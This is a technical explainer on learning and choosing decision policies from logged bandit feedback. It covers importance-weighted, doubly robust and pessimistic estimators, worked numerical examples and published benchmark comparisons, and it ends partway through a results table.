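# Choosing policies from logged feedback: counterfactual risk estimates, variance penalties and degenerate solutions

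## Logs that record feedback for one choice only

Off-policy learning is a part of machine learning in which a learner works out a better decision rule from the records of an older one, without running a new experiment. Search engines, online shops, news sites and advertising systems all produce such records. For each visit, they store what the system knew about the visitor, what it showed and how the visitor responded. Storage costs little, and these systems collect millions of records. However, the records don't show how the same visitor would have responded to a different article or advertisement.

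Learning from such logs is also called "counterfactual learning" or "batch learning from logged bandit feedback". "Bandit" refers to slot machines, where a gambler who pulls one arm learns what that arm pays but nothing about the other arms. The problem also arises outside the web. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a doctor, who learns how a patient fared under one treatment but not how the same patient would have fared under another.

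### Contexts, actions and policies

In each round, the system receives a context x, such as a user's location and reading history, and picks an action a from a set of candidates, for example one of ten articles. It then observes the loss δ(x, a) for that action only. Lower losses are better. Some authors use rewards instead, which are losses with the sign reversed.

We assume the rounds are independent, so what the system shows one visitor does not change who arrives next. This makes the problem easier than general reinforcement learning. The assumption fails in some neighbouring fields. Dudík and colleagues point to research on treatment sequences in medicine, where the drug a patient takes this month affects their condition next month.

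A policy π assigns a probability to each possible action in each context, and the system draws its action at random with those probabilities. A policy that always picks the same action in a given context is a special case, with one probability at 1 and the rest at 0. The logging policy, π0, is the policy that chose the actions in the log. The propensity, p = π0(a | x), is the probability with which it chose the logged action a in context x, and ideally the system stores this number when it chooses the action. The log is a list of n entries, each containing (context, action, loss, propensity).

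The quantity of interest is the risk of a policy, its expected loss if deployed:

R(π) = E over contexts x, E over actions a drawn from π(· | x), of δ(x, a)

The direct way to measure a policy's risk is to deploy the policy and average the losses. Companies do this in A/B tests, which send part of the traffic to the new system and compare it with the old one. These tests take time and expose real users to policies that may be bad. With a log, it might be possible to estimate the risk without the delay or the exposure.

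### Why the log cannot stand in for labelled data

In supervised learning, every training example carries its correct answer. If a photograph is labelled "cat", a programmer can compute the loss of "cat", "dog" and every other answer a classifier might give. A log records feedback only for the choice that was made. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, call such logs both biased and incomplete.

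The bias arises because the logging policy shows some options more often than others. Suppose a site shows article A to a random 90% of its visitors and article B to the rest, and that 5% of those who see A click on it, compared with 15% of those who see B. Out of 1,000 visits, the log will hold about 45 clicks on A and 15 on B, an overall rate of 6%. That rate is correct for the logging policy, but it is well below the 15% that a policy showing B to everyone would get, because A fills nine tenths of the log.

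Logs are also incomplete. Even when all choices appear in equal proportions, a log records the loss of only one choice per visit. Swaminathan and Joachims illustrate this with a system that assigns topics to documents. The feedback is the number of topic labels the system got right, but not which ones. With q possible labels, each document has 2^q possible answers, and a full set of correct labels determines the loss of every answer. In one of their datasets q is 14, so one fully labelled document carries about as much information as 16,384 pieces of logged feedback.

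The two defects need different remedies. Known propensities show exactly how over-represented each action is, so a learner can use them to calculate a correction for the bias. Unobserved losses can't be calculated this way, so the learner has to guess them from similar cases or do without them.

### Importance weights and support

The arithmetic uses the importance weight, the candidate policy's probability of a logged action divided by its propensity:

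w = π(a | x) / π0(a | x)

In the two-article example, a policy that always shows B gives each logged showing of B a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each showing of A a weight of 0. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS), the basic estimator in the field, multiplies each logged loss by its weight and averages the results.

Dividing by the propensity requires it to be non-zero. An action has support in a context if the logging policy gives it a non-zero probability there, and the logging policy has full support if this holds for every action in every context. Dudík and colleagues state that evaluating a single policy requires every action it might choose in a context to have support there.

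More data does not help where support is missing. If a site never shows article C, its log will be the same whether every visitor would love C or hate it, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the log alone. Swaminathan and Joachims note that when the logging policy lacks full support, it is easy to construct cases in which learning stays suboptimal even with unlimited data. They add that the logging policy needs to explore the actions with favourable losses well, and that spreading probability more widely is not in itself an improvement.

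Full support also doesn't guarantee that a log contains most of the possible actions. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, released a log of over 103 million banner advertisement displays from the advertising company Criteo. The action is the choice of products to fill the banner, and every possible filling had a non-zero probability. For banners with six slots, the candidate pool holds up to about sixty products, which allows some 36 billion ordered fillings. The log has only 14 million displays of such banners, so nearly all of these fillings never appear in it. Among those that do appear, the least likely had a propensity of about 4 in 10 quadrillion, so an estimate for a policy that favoured it would give that single entry an enormous weight.

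The problem grows with the number of actions. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) covers recommender catalogues with thousands or millions of items, where the logging policy rarely or never selects many items in some contexts.

### Evaluating, selecting and learning

People put logs to three uses, and the demands differ.

In policy evaluation, an engineer has one new policy and wants to know its risk. The policy exists before anyone consults the log, so chance events in the log, such as which user saw which article, have not influenced it.

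A team may instead have a handful of candidates and want the best. According to Swaminathan and Joachims, teams typically choose among them with A/B tests, which deploy the candidates and collect new data for each. Some earlier methods use the log to estimate every candidate's risk and pick the candidate with the lowest estimate. The log then has only a small influence on the outcome, because it is used only to select among a few policies that people wrote for other reasons.

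Learning involves searching a whole class of policies, usually an infinite one. Policies in a common class score each action by a weighted sum of features of the context and the action, then turn the scores into probabilities. Each setting of the weights gives a different policy. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to lower the estimated risk, so the resulting policy depends on the log, including its chance variations. An estimator may therefore work badly for learning even if it works well for evaluation.

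### A log with four entries

In a small example log, four users each visit once, and each user is a different context. The system chooses uniformly at random among ten possible actions, so every propensity is 0.1 and every action has support. A loss of −1 means the user liked the result, and a loss of 0 means the user did not.

| User | Logged action | Propensity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | −1 |
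| 2 | 7 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.1 | −1 |

With four users and ten actions, there are forty possible losses. The log records only four of them, one for each user's chosen action, whereas a labelled dataset would contain all forty.

The log-copying policy puts as much probability as it can on the logged actions. In this log, it can put probability 1 on each of them (action 3 for user 1, action 7 for user 2, action 1 for user 3 and action 9 for user 4). All four importance weights are then 1/0.1 = 10, the highest value possible in this log. The log-avoiding policy puts no probability on any logged action, for example by choosing evenly among the nine other actions for each user, so its four weights are all 0. The logging policy has a weight of 1 on every entry.

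Neither definition refers to the losses, so both policies would stay the same if every user's verdict were reversed. The log-copying policy repeats action 1 for user 3, who disliked it, along with the three actions that went well. The log-avoiding policy drops all four. Someone trying to choose well would presumably keep the actions for users 1, 2 and 4 and try something else for user 3.

Both policies need a policy class flexible enough to treat every user separately. That is easy here because no context occurs twice. If user 1 had visited twice and received action 3 once and action 5 once, no policy could give both actions probability 1, so the log-copying policy would have to split its probability between them. Real contexts, with thousands of features each, seldom repeat exactly.

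### Turning a labelled dataset into a log

Blank losses also make it hard to test a learning method, because a real log lacks the losses needed to check the policy the method produced. The standard solution is to start from complete data and then hide most of it. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022) credits this procedure to 2009 work by Beygelzimer and Langford.

1. Take a labelled dataset and treat each possible label as an action. The loss of an action follows from comparing it with the true label.
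2. Train a weak classifier on a small share of the examples. Its output probabilities serve as the logging policy.
3. For each training example, draw one label from this policy. Record the label, its probability and its loss, and hide the losses of all other labels.
4. Give the resulting log to the learning method under test.
5. Score the learned policy on separate test examples whose labels are all known.

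The details vary with what the experimenter wants to study. Swaminathan and Joachims trained their logging policy on 5% of the labelled data and went through the training set four times, drawing a new answer for each document on each pass. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* used 10% and limited the logger's training so that it would not become overconfident and give some actions too little probability. Dudík and colleagues chose labels uniformly at random instead of using a classifier. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) prevented the logger from choosing some actions. Aouali's thesis, from March 2026, still uses the method, with a parameter that adjusts the logging policy from uniform choice to good performance.

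The last step is what makes the method valuable. For each test example the experimenter knows the loss of every action and the probability that the learned policy gives it, so the expected loss is a plain sum:

R(π) on the test set = average over test examples x of [ sum over actions a of π(a | x) × δ(x, a) ]

Calculating the true loss on the fully labelled test set requires no importance weights and doesn't depend on which actions were randomly drawn. The result is exact for those examples, though they are only a sample of the contexts that might occur. If a learner achieved a low estimated risk by exploiting missing feedback in the log, its true test loss will reveal this. Fully labelled data also makes it possible to test an estimator on its own. Dudík and colleagues computed a classifier's true error on such data, then repeatedly hid some of the losses, choosing at random each of the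 500 times, and compared the resulting estimates with the true error.

Simulated logs are less realistic than real ones because, as Dudík and colleagues point out, the examples come from the real world but the exploration and the partial feedback are simulated. Propensities in a simulated log are exact. When the same researchers used 1.2 million records from a real search engine, practical constraints meant that the stored probabilities, which they described as a "best effort", did not always match the true ones. Labels also give more consistent feedback than users do, since a wrong label is wrong every time, whereas a user may ignore a good article because of an interruption.

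In the Criteo log, the set of candidate products changes from one display to the next. To save space, the compilers kept only a random 10% of the displays that drew no click, and any estimate has to correct for this. The log also lacks the losses for choices that were not made, so Lefortier and colleagues had to score learned policies with importance-weighted estimates. They compared learning methods only on banners with a single slot because the estimates for larger banners varied too much.

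Policies can also be tested in a simulator. In *Learning from Bandit Feedback*, Jeunen, Mykhaylov and colleagues (2019) compared methods in RecoGym, a product recommendation simulator, where they could deploy each learned policy on 30,000 simulated users and count the clicks. This resembles an A/B test, except that the simulator's designers determine how the users behave.

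## Estimating a policy's risk from another policy's log

Inverse propensity scoring rests on a short piece of algebra, a change of measure. Multiplying and dividing each term of a policy's risk by the logging policy's probability leaves the risk unchanged:

R(π) = E over x of [ sum over a of π(a | x) × δ(x, a) ]

R(π) = E over x of [ sum over a of π0(a | x) × (π(a | x) / π0(a | x)) × δ(x, a) ]

The fraction in the second line is the importance weight w. The line as a whole is the expected value of w × δ when the logging policy picks the actions, and a log is a sample of exactly such picks. The average over its n entries is the IPS estimate:

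IPS(π) = (1/n) × sum over i of w_i δ_i, with w_i = π(a_i | x_i) / p_i

Each term w_i δ_i has expected value R(π), so their average does too. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over all the logs the same logging policy might have produced is the true risk. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, trace the estimator back at least to Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

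In the example of the site with two articles, the log of 1,000 visits contains about 15 clicks on article B, each with a loss of −1. For a policy that always shows B, each of these clicks has a weight of 10, so the estimate is −150/1,000 = −0.15. This matches B's true click rate of 15%.

The proof requires three conditions. The propensities must be the true ones. The logging policy must give positive probability to every action that π might choose, because an action it never picks drops out of the second sum, as if its loss were 0. Finally, π must be chosen independently of the log, because the proof treats π(a | x) as fixed while the logged actions vary at random.

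### Why small propensities inflate the variance

An estimator can be right on average and far off on the one log a company has. Agarwal and Kakade split the variance of IPS into two parts:

Variance of IPS = (1/n) × ( E[ w² × σ²(x, a) ] + Var[ w × m(x, a) ] )

Here m(x, a) is the mean loss of an action in a context, σ²(x, a) is the variance of that loss, and both outer operations are taken over the logging policy's choices. The first part comes from noisy feedback, such as when a reader clicks today but would not have clicked tomorrow. The second comes from the random choice of context and action and remains even if every loss is perfectly predictable. Both parts grow with the square of the weight.

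For the policy that always shows B, each log entry contributes −1/p if the site showed B and the visitor clicked, and 0 otherwise, where p is the probability that the site showed B. If B's click rate is q, the variance per entry is q/p − q². With q = 0.15 and p = 0.1, the variance is 1.48, and the standard error over 1,000 visits is 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points if the policy were deployed to 1,000 visitors. If the site had shown B to 1% of its visitors, the standard error would be 12.2 points, nearly as large as the click rate. That log would contain about ten showings of B, each with a weight of 100, so one click more or less would move the estimate by ten points.

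Agarwal and Kakade also bound the error on a single log. Write L for ln(2/η), where η is the probability that the bound fails. The simpler bound, for losses between −1 and 0, uses only the largest possible weight:

error ≤ w_max × √( L / 2n )

For the original log, with w_max = 10 and η = 0.05, the bound is 43 percentage points, too wide to be of any use. A sharper bound uses the variance V of a single entry as well:

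error ≤ √( 2VL / n ) + 2 × w_max × L / 3n

It gives about 13 points on the same log. The term containing the largest weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so with enough data the width depends mainly on the variance. This helps when two policies usually agree and only rarely differ sharply, because the largest weight is then high while the variance stays moderate.

### Clipping the weights

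Since large weights cause most of the variance, many practitioners limit them. One method caps the weight at a threshold M, using min(w, M). Another raises propensities below 1/M to 1/M, using π(a | x) / max(p, 1/M) as the weight. A third, which Agarwal and Kakade also describe, sets every weight above the threshold to zero.

The cap and the floor agree when a policy chooses its action with certainty, but otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose both policies give an action a probability of 0.01, so that its weight is 1. A cap of 5 leaves the weight unchanged, while a floor of 0.2 on the logging probability reduces it to 0.05.

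All versions introduce bias. With a cap, and losses between −1 and 0, the expected estimate is too high by

E[ max(w − M, 0) × |δ| ]

so the policy looks worse than it is. This error does not shrink as the log grows. Whether clipping pays depends on how much variance it removes, as the policy that always shows B illustrates over 1,000 visits:

| Share of visitors shown B | Cap on the weight | Average estimated click rate | Standard error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
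|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 15% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 5 | 7.5% | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| 1% | none | 15% | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 1% | 50 | 7.5% | 6.1 | 9.7 |

In both cases, the cap halves the weight and therefore the average estimate. With 100 showings of B, clipping adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing variance. With ten showings, clipping reduces the total error, though the estimate is still poor.

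Clipping also changes which policy scores best. Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, worked out which action each estimator would favour with unlimited data. Plain IPS favours the best action that has support. A propensity floor τ multiplies an action's reward by π0(a | x) / max(π0(a | x), τ), which lowers the score of any action with a logging probability below τ. Suppose a site shows one article to 98% of visitors and another to 2%, and their click rates are 5% and 15%. A floor of 0.1 scores the first article at 5% and the second at 3%, so a learner would choose the worse article even with unlimited data.

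### Predicting the missing losses

The direct method doesn't use importance weights. The analyst fits a model δ̂(x, a) that predicts the loss of any action in any context, typically by regression on the log, and then treats the predictions as if they were real losses:

DM(π) = (1/n) × sum over i of [ sum over a of π(a | x_i) × δ̂(x_i, a) ]

This method does not divide by small probabilities, so its variance is usually far below that of IPS. It can also score actions without support, although such a score is pure extrapolation. Its usual weakness is bias, which is the model's average error over the actions that π would choose. Dudík and colleagues note that analysts usually fit the model without knowing π, so it may be accurate for actions the logging policy often chose and inaccurate for those π would choose most. Agarwal and Kakade add that more data may not help. For example, a linear model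 of a strongly non-linear loss will stay wrong however long the log becomes.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the log to correct it:

DR(π) = (1/n) × sum over i of [ sum over a of π(a | x_i) × δ̂(x_i, a) + w_i × (δ_i − δ̂(x_i, a_i)) ]

The second term is IPS applied to the model's errors instead of the losses. If the propensities are right, this term cancels the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. If the model is right, its errors average to zero, so wrong propensities add no bias. The estimator is called doubly robust because either condition is enough to make it unbiased.

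In practice both inputs are somewhat wrong. Let Δ be the model's error and ρ the true propensity divided by the one the analyst uses. Dudík and colleagues derive the following biases, each averaged over the actions π would choose:

| Estimator | Bias | True mean loss −0.5, model predicts −0.4, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | m × (1 − ρ) | 0.05 in size |
| Direct method | Δ | 0.10 |
| Doubly robust | Δ × (1 − ρ) | 0.01 |

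The doubly robust estimate is off by the model's error multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the true propensity divided by the recorded one. When both factors are small, their product is much smaller than either, but large propensity errors can make the estimate worse than the direct method's. If the recorded propensities are a third of the true ones, 1 − ρ equals −2, and the doubly robust estimate is off by twice as much as the direct method's.

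A good model also lowers the variance, but only one part of it. In Agarwal and Kakade's decomposition, the noise term E[w²σ²] is the same for the doubly robust estimator as for IPS. For the policy that always shows B, this term accounts for 1.28 of the per-entry variance of 1.48, because a click is a yes-or-no event that a model of average losses cannot predict. Even a perfect model would lower the standard error only from 3.8 to 3.6 percentage points.

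Dudík and colleagues compared the three estimators on nine classification datasets, using a linear loss model. The direct method had a large bias. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller overall error. Its lead over IPS grew when they trained classifiers on the estimated losses. But in classification data the label fixes each answer's loss, so the noise term vanishes. These are the best conditions for the doubly robust estimator, which reduces only the other term. The gain is likely to be smaller on click logs.

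The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the loss model is fixed, like the policy. Fitting the model to the same log entries used in the estimate breaks this assumption. Agarwal and Kakade recommend splitting the log in half, fitting a model on each half, using each model to compute an estimate on the other half, and averaging the two estimates. Dudík and colleagues did not split the log in their learning experiments because they wanted to use all the data, and they expected the resulting dependence to be weak.

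### The four-entry log worked through

In the small log from the previous section, the logged losses are −1, −1, 0 and −1. The uniform policy is also the logging policy, so its weights are 1 and IPS gives −3/4 = −0.75. The log-copying policy has weights of 10, so IPS gives (−10 − 10 + 0 − 10)/4 = −7.5, even though every true risk lies between −1 and 0.

Suppose the loss model predicts −0.5 for every user and action, a constant that serves as a baseline. We can think of the doubly robust estimator as filling in the missing cells of the table of losses. For user 1, the nine unshown actions get the predicted −0.5, and the logged action gets −0.5 + (−1 + 0.5)/0.1 = −5.5. For user 3, who disliked the result, the logged action gets −0.5 + (0 + 0.5)/0.1 = +4.5. The log-copying policy then scores (−5.5 − 5.5 + 4.5 − 5.5)/4 = −3.0.

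IPS fills in the same table with zeros for every action the system did not show, and −10 for the logged actions of users 1, 2 and 4. The last policy below keeps these three actions and gives user 3 a different one.

| Policy | IPS | IPS, weights capped at 5 | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (logging policy) | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Log-copying | −7.5 | −3.75 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
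| Log-avoiding | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Keep the three liked actions, change user 3's | −7.5 | −3.75 | −0.5 | −4.25 |

IPS gives the log-copying policy the same estimate as the sensible one in the last row. User 3's logged loss is 0, so repeating the disliked action adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight. The doubly robust estimator gives the two policies different estimates because its model predicts a lower loss for a typical action than the 0 logged for the action user 3 disliked. The direct method's estimates stay within the possible range, but with a constant model they are the same for every policy.

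Three of the four estimators give the log-copying policy a risk below −1, which no policy can have. Clipping the weights at 5 halves the IPS estimate but leaves it far below −1. A cap of about 1.33 would bring it back to −1, but few policies that differ much from the logging policy could then be scored fairly. Capping the weights in the doubly robust formula at 5 gives −1.75, which is still too low.

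The proof that IPS is unbiased still holds, because it applies to policies fixed in advance and the log-copying policy was not. If someone had written down the actions 3, 7, 1 and 9 beforehand, the logging policy would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking all four. In the many logs with few or no matches, the same policy would have scored near 0, which would balance the extreme scores.

### Estimated propensities

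Many systems never stored their propensities, or stored them inaccurately. An analyst can then train a model to predict the logged action from the context and use the predicted probability as the propensity. Errors in this model carry over into the IPS estimate. If the site showed B to 10% of visitors but the model estimates 5%, each click on B counts 20 times instead of 10, and the estimated click rate doubles to 30%.

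*Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (Narita, Yasui and Yata, 2019) proves that, for large logs and under certain conditions, estimated propensities give a variance at least as low as the true ones, and usually a lower one. Suppose the site meant to show B to 10% of 1,000 visitors but by chance showed it 120 times and got 18 clicks. With the true propensity of 0.1, the estimated click rate for B is 180/1,000, or 18%. With the observed share of 0.12, it is 18/120, or 15%. The observed share corrects for the excess showings of B that this log contains by chance.

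The theorem assumes that every action has a positive probability in every context and that the estimated propensities approach the true ones fast enough as the log grows. The context must also contain whatever the logging policy used to choose actions. If an editor picked articles partly by a feature the log omits, and that feature also affects clicks, a propensity model can't correct for it.

Narita and colleagues tested the method on 57,619 rounds from the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent, whose algorithm chose among four designs for each advertisement. They built a policy from one week of data by picking the design that appeared to perform best in each context. They then estimated the policy's performance using data from the following three days, which had played no part in choosing the policy. The estimator was a self-normalised version of IPS, which divides by the sum of the weights.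 Using estimated propensities instead of the true ones narrowed the confidence intervals by 7% to 34%, depending on the prediction model and the policy.

In the company's rescaled units, the new policy scored 1.140 ± 0.171 with the true propensities, not clearly different from the logging policy's 1.036. With propensities from gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, it scored 1.197 ± 0.131 against 1.047. Narita and colleagues conclude that the new policy would raise the click rate by 10–15%, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. With a third prediction model, a random forest, the logging policy's score of 1.036 falls just inside the new policy's interval, which starts at 1.035. These comparisons also leave out the uncertainty in the logging policy's own score.

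### Comparisons on large datasets

The Criteo log of banner advertisements shows these effects at full scale. Lefortier and colleagues first used it to score a policy that fills banners uniformly at random. On single-slot banners, the average inverse propensity is about 12 and the largest is 536,000. The IPS estimate for the random policy on these banners is 48.0 clicks per 10,000 displays, with a 99% interval of ± 6.3. That interval is almost fifty times as wide as the logging policy's interval from the same displays, which is ± 0.13. On three-slot banners, the estimate for the random policy is 62 ± 59.

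The mean weight has an expected value of 1, but for the random policy it was 0.98 on single-slot banners, 0.37 on five-slot banners and 0.51 on six-slot banners, and the 99% intervals for these figures exclude 1. This is probably because much of the expected weight belongs to extremely rare fillings, most of which never appear even in a log of this size. The computed intervals can't account for displays missing from the log, so they are too narrow for larger banners.

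To compare learning methods, Lefortier and colleagues split the 21 million single-slot displays at random into thirds for training, tuning and testing. All the methods used the same kind of policy and differed in what they optimised. One of them, POEM, is Swaminathan and Joachims's method, which adds a variance penalty to IPS. The scores are IPS estimates on the test third:

| Policy | Estimated clicks per 10,000 displays | 99% interval |
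|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 44.7 | ± 2.1 |
| Logging policy | 53.5 | ± 0.2 |
| Trained to predict clicks | 48.4 | ± 3.3 |
| Trained on IPS | 54.1 | ± 2.5 |
| Trained on the doubly robust estimate | 57.4 | ± 14.0 |
| Trained with POEM | 58.0 | ± 3.4 |

Using the direct method to predict clicks and choose the product with the best prediction did worse than the logging policy, the system already in place. Only POEM's interval lies wholly above the logging policy's. The doubly robust policy's interval is so wide that the policy might be the best or the worst in the table, which suggests that it often chose products the logging policy rarely showed. Nobody deployed these policies, so the ranking depends on the same kind of estimate that the methods were trained to improve, though on fresh data. Lefortier and colleagues also did little tuning for the doubly robust method and POEM.

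In a more recent comparison, Aouali and Sakhi found that estimators with lower error did not reliably produce better policies. They trained policies on recommendation data from MovieLens, Twitch and GoodReads, with 60,000, 200,000 and 1 million possible actions. IPS with smoothed weights, for example, had a larger estimation error than a method that groups similar actions into clusters, but it produced policies that earned more reward.

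Their explanation is that estimates of this kind are hard to optimise. An algorithm that improves the policy in small steps can stall for more steps as the number of actions grows, or settle on one of many poor local optima. In their tests, small changes to the training settings made performance collapse. Limiting the policy to actions with support made training much steadier.

The best policies came from a simpler objective, which weights the log-probability of each logged action by its reward and, in some versions, divides it by a clipped propensity. This objective is useless as an estimate of a policy's value, and Aouali and Sakhi say that it cannot be used to compare finished policies. That comparison still requires an estimator such as IPS.

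## What happens when the policy with the lowest estimate is chosen

When the policy with the lowest estimated risk is chosen, its estimate is too low on average, even if the estimate for each candidate is unbiased. This happens because chance errors that lower a policy's estimate also make that policy more likely to be chosen.

The proof is short. In any log, the lowest of N estimates is at most the estimate of candidate j, whichever candidate j is. Averaging over all possible logs gives

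E[ min over k of IPS(π_k) ] ≤ E[ IPS(π_j) ] = R(π_j)

This holds for every j, including the candidate with the lowest true risk. The chosen policy can't have a lower true risk than that candidate, so

E[ lowest estimate ] ≤ lowest true risk ≤ E[ true risk of the chosen policy ]

Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, prove both inequalities for rewards and call the gap between the two ends "optimistic bias".

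### The size of the bias

Suppose all candidates have the same true risk, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. The winner of 10 candidates then looks about 1.5s better than it is, the winner of 100 about 2.5s better, and the winner of 1,000 about 3.2s better. In the example of the site that shows article B to 10% of its visitors, s was 3.8 percentage points. If every policy had that standard error and a true click rate of 15%, the winner of 10 would appear to have a click rate of about 21%, and the winner of 100 about 25%.

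Estimates computed from the same log have positively correlated errors, which reduces the bias. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the figures above are multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves them.

When all candidates are equally good, the team loses nothing by its choice, but its forecast is too optimistic. When some estimates are much noisier than others, the noise can also lead the team to choose a worse policy. Suppose a site shows one main article to 90% of its visitors and ten others to 1% each. The main article's true click rate is 15%, and each of the others has a rate of 12%. Over 1,000 visits, the estimate for the main article stays near 15%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. As in the earlier example, each click on an article shown to 1% of visitors adds 10 points to that article's estimate.

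Two clicks are therefore usually enough for a rare article to beat the main one. Each rare article has a 34% chance of getting at least two clicks, so in about 98% of logs at least one of the ten does. The winning article's estimated click rate is about 31% on average, while its true rate is 12%. A team that chooses by these estimates will almost always replace the better article with a worse one.

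Poor coverage can also make a good policy look bad. Suppose the main article has one rival, which the site shows to 0.1% of visitors and which has a true click rate of 20%. In 82% of logs the rival gets no clicks, so its estimate is 0 and the team keeps the worse article. Saito and Nomura cite a 2018 result by Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill that IPS can pick the worse of two policies more than half the time. A single poorly covered policy usually looks worse than it is, but when there are many, one of them usually gets a high estimate by chance and is chosen.

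### Bounds that hold for every candidate at once

The error bounds of the previous section also assume a policy fixed in advance, so they don't solve the problem. A 95% bound can fail on up to 5% of logs. If a team computes such bounds for 100 candidates, and each fails independently on 5% of logs, at least one fails on 99.4% of logs. The chosen policy is particularly likely to be one whose bound has failed, because a policy is more likely to have the lowest estimate when its risk is greatly underestimated.

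The standard fix uses the union bound, which is the fact that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each of N bounds fails with probability η/N, then all N hold together with probability at least 1 − η. When they all hold, the bound for the team's chosen policy is valid, however the team makes the choice.

In Agarwal and Kakade's bounds, covering all N candidate policies at once changes L = ln(2/η) to ln(2N/η), so the bounds widen slowly as N grows. For η = 0.05, their simpler bound is 1.5 times as wide with 100 candidates as with one, and 2.2 times as wide with a million. An infinite policy class needs a different argument, in which a measure of the class's complexity replaces ln N. Swaminathan and Joachims's counterfactual risk minimisation starts from a bound of this kind.

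Valid bounds tell the team how wrong the winner's estimate might be, but they can also improve the choice. Let c(π) be a margin of error such that |IPS(π) − R(π)| ≤ c(π) for all candidates at once. Choosing the lowest estimate guarantees

R(chosen) ≤ R(best) + c(best) + c(chosen)

Choosing the lowest value of IPS(π) + c(π), the upper end of the interval, guarantees

R(chosen) ≤ R(best) + 2c(best)

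The first guarantee includes the margin of the chosen policy, which may be the worst-covered candidate, so it is useful only if every candidate has a small margin. The second guarantee needs good coverage only for the best policy, because a badly covered policy must have a very low estimate to be chosen. Researchers call the rule behind the second guarantee pessimism. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, credit Jin and colleagues (2025) with showing that it also works for learning from a whole policy class, provided the learner knows the logging policy.

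In the example with ten rare articles, suppose the team subtracts two standard errors, calculated from the log, from each estimated click rate. The main article then scores about 12.6%. A rare article needs about seven clicks to win, and the team picks a worse article in well under 1% of logs instead of 98%. However, the rule also rejects most rare articles that really are better. One with a true click rate of 30%, twice that of the main article, would win in only about 4% of logs.

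### Selection by a lower confidence bound

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, developed a bound for this purpose. They work with a policy's value, its expected reward, so they choose the policy with the highest lower bound. Their estimate, SN, is self-normalised IPS, which divides by the sum of the weights and so always lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for x of at least 2,

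value ≥ B × (SN − ε) − √( x / 2n )

where any negative result counts as 0.

The margin ε covers chance in the logged actions. To calculate it, the analyst replaces one logged action at a time with a new draw from the logging policy and adds up the squares of the resulting quantities:

V = sum over k of the expected value of (entry k's share of the total weight before the replacement + its share after)²

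ε = √( 2(V + U) × (x + ½ ln(1 + V/U)) )

Here U is the average of V over all the logs that the same contexts could have produced. If the candidate equals the logging policy, every entry has 1/n of the weight and V shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If one entry holds most of the weight, V stays large however long the log is.

The factor B, at most 1, corrects for the bias from dividing by a random total. It is close to 1 if removing any single entry leaves the total weight near n. The last term accounts for the randomness in which contexts arrived. The analyst estimates V, U and B by simulating thousands of new draws, which requires the logging policy's probability for every action in each logged context, not just the stored propensities of the logged actions.

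The proof as first published contained a mistake. The corrected version assumes that in each context exactly one action has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. This assumption fits classification, but not a site where a visitor might like several articles or none.

Kuzborskij and colleagues tested the bound on classification datasets turned into logs, with a logging policy that was systematically wrong about two of the labels. There were three candidates. An "ideal" policy strongly favoured the true label, and the two others came from maximising the IPS estimate and the SN estimate, apparently on the same log that later scored them. On the dataset called Letter, with 20,000 examples, the average figures were:

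| Candidate | SN estimate | ε | B | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.912 | 0.241 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Trained on IPS | 0.425 | 0.665 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Trained on SN | 0.984 | 0.833 | 0.97 | 0.13 |

The last column combines the averages in the other columns with the small term for contexts. The policy trained on SN has the best estimate, but its margin is more than three times that of the ideal policy. On seven of the eight real datasets, it ranks above the ideal policy by the SN estimate alone.

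Choosing policies by the new bound gave an average test reward of 0.90 or 0.91 on all eight datasets. Choosing by the doubly robust estimate gave between 0.21 and 0.91, with less than 0.80 on seven of the datasets. On an artificial dataset with 5,000 log entries, the new bound reached 1.000 over ten trials and the doubly robust estimate 0.896. A competing bound, based on IPS with smoothed weights, reached only 0.710, so a loose bound can lead to a worse choice than a plain estimate.

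These tests favour pessimism, because the best candidate was also fairly well covered and much better than the others. The union bound also doesn't strictly apply to candidates trained on the same log used to score them.

A later comparison avoids this problem by training on separate data. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, used 11 datasets with ten runs each. They made the rewards noisy and added the logging policy to the candidates. Their own bound uses the logarithm to dampen large weights. In a log of 1,000 visits, for example, a click with a weight of 100 counts as about 45. The rest of the bound is the same for every candidate, so the rule is simply to choose the lowest dampened estimate. The totals over 110 runs were:

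| Selection rule | Worse than the logging policy | Neither worse nor the best | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS estimate | 11 | 24 | 75 |
| Self-normalised estimate | 10 | 15 | 85 |
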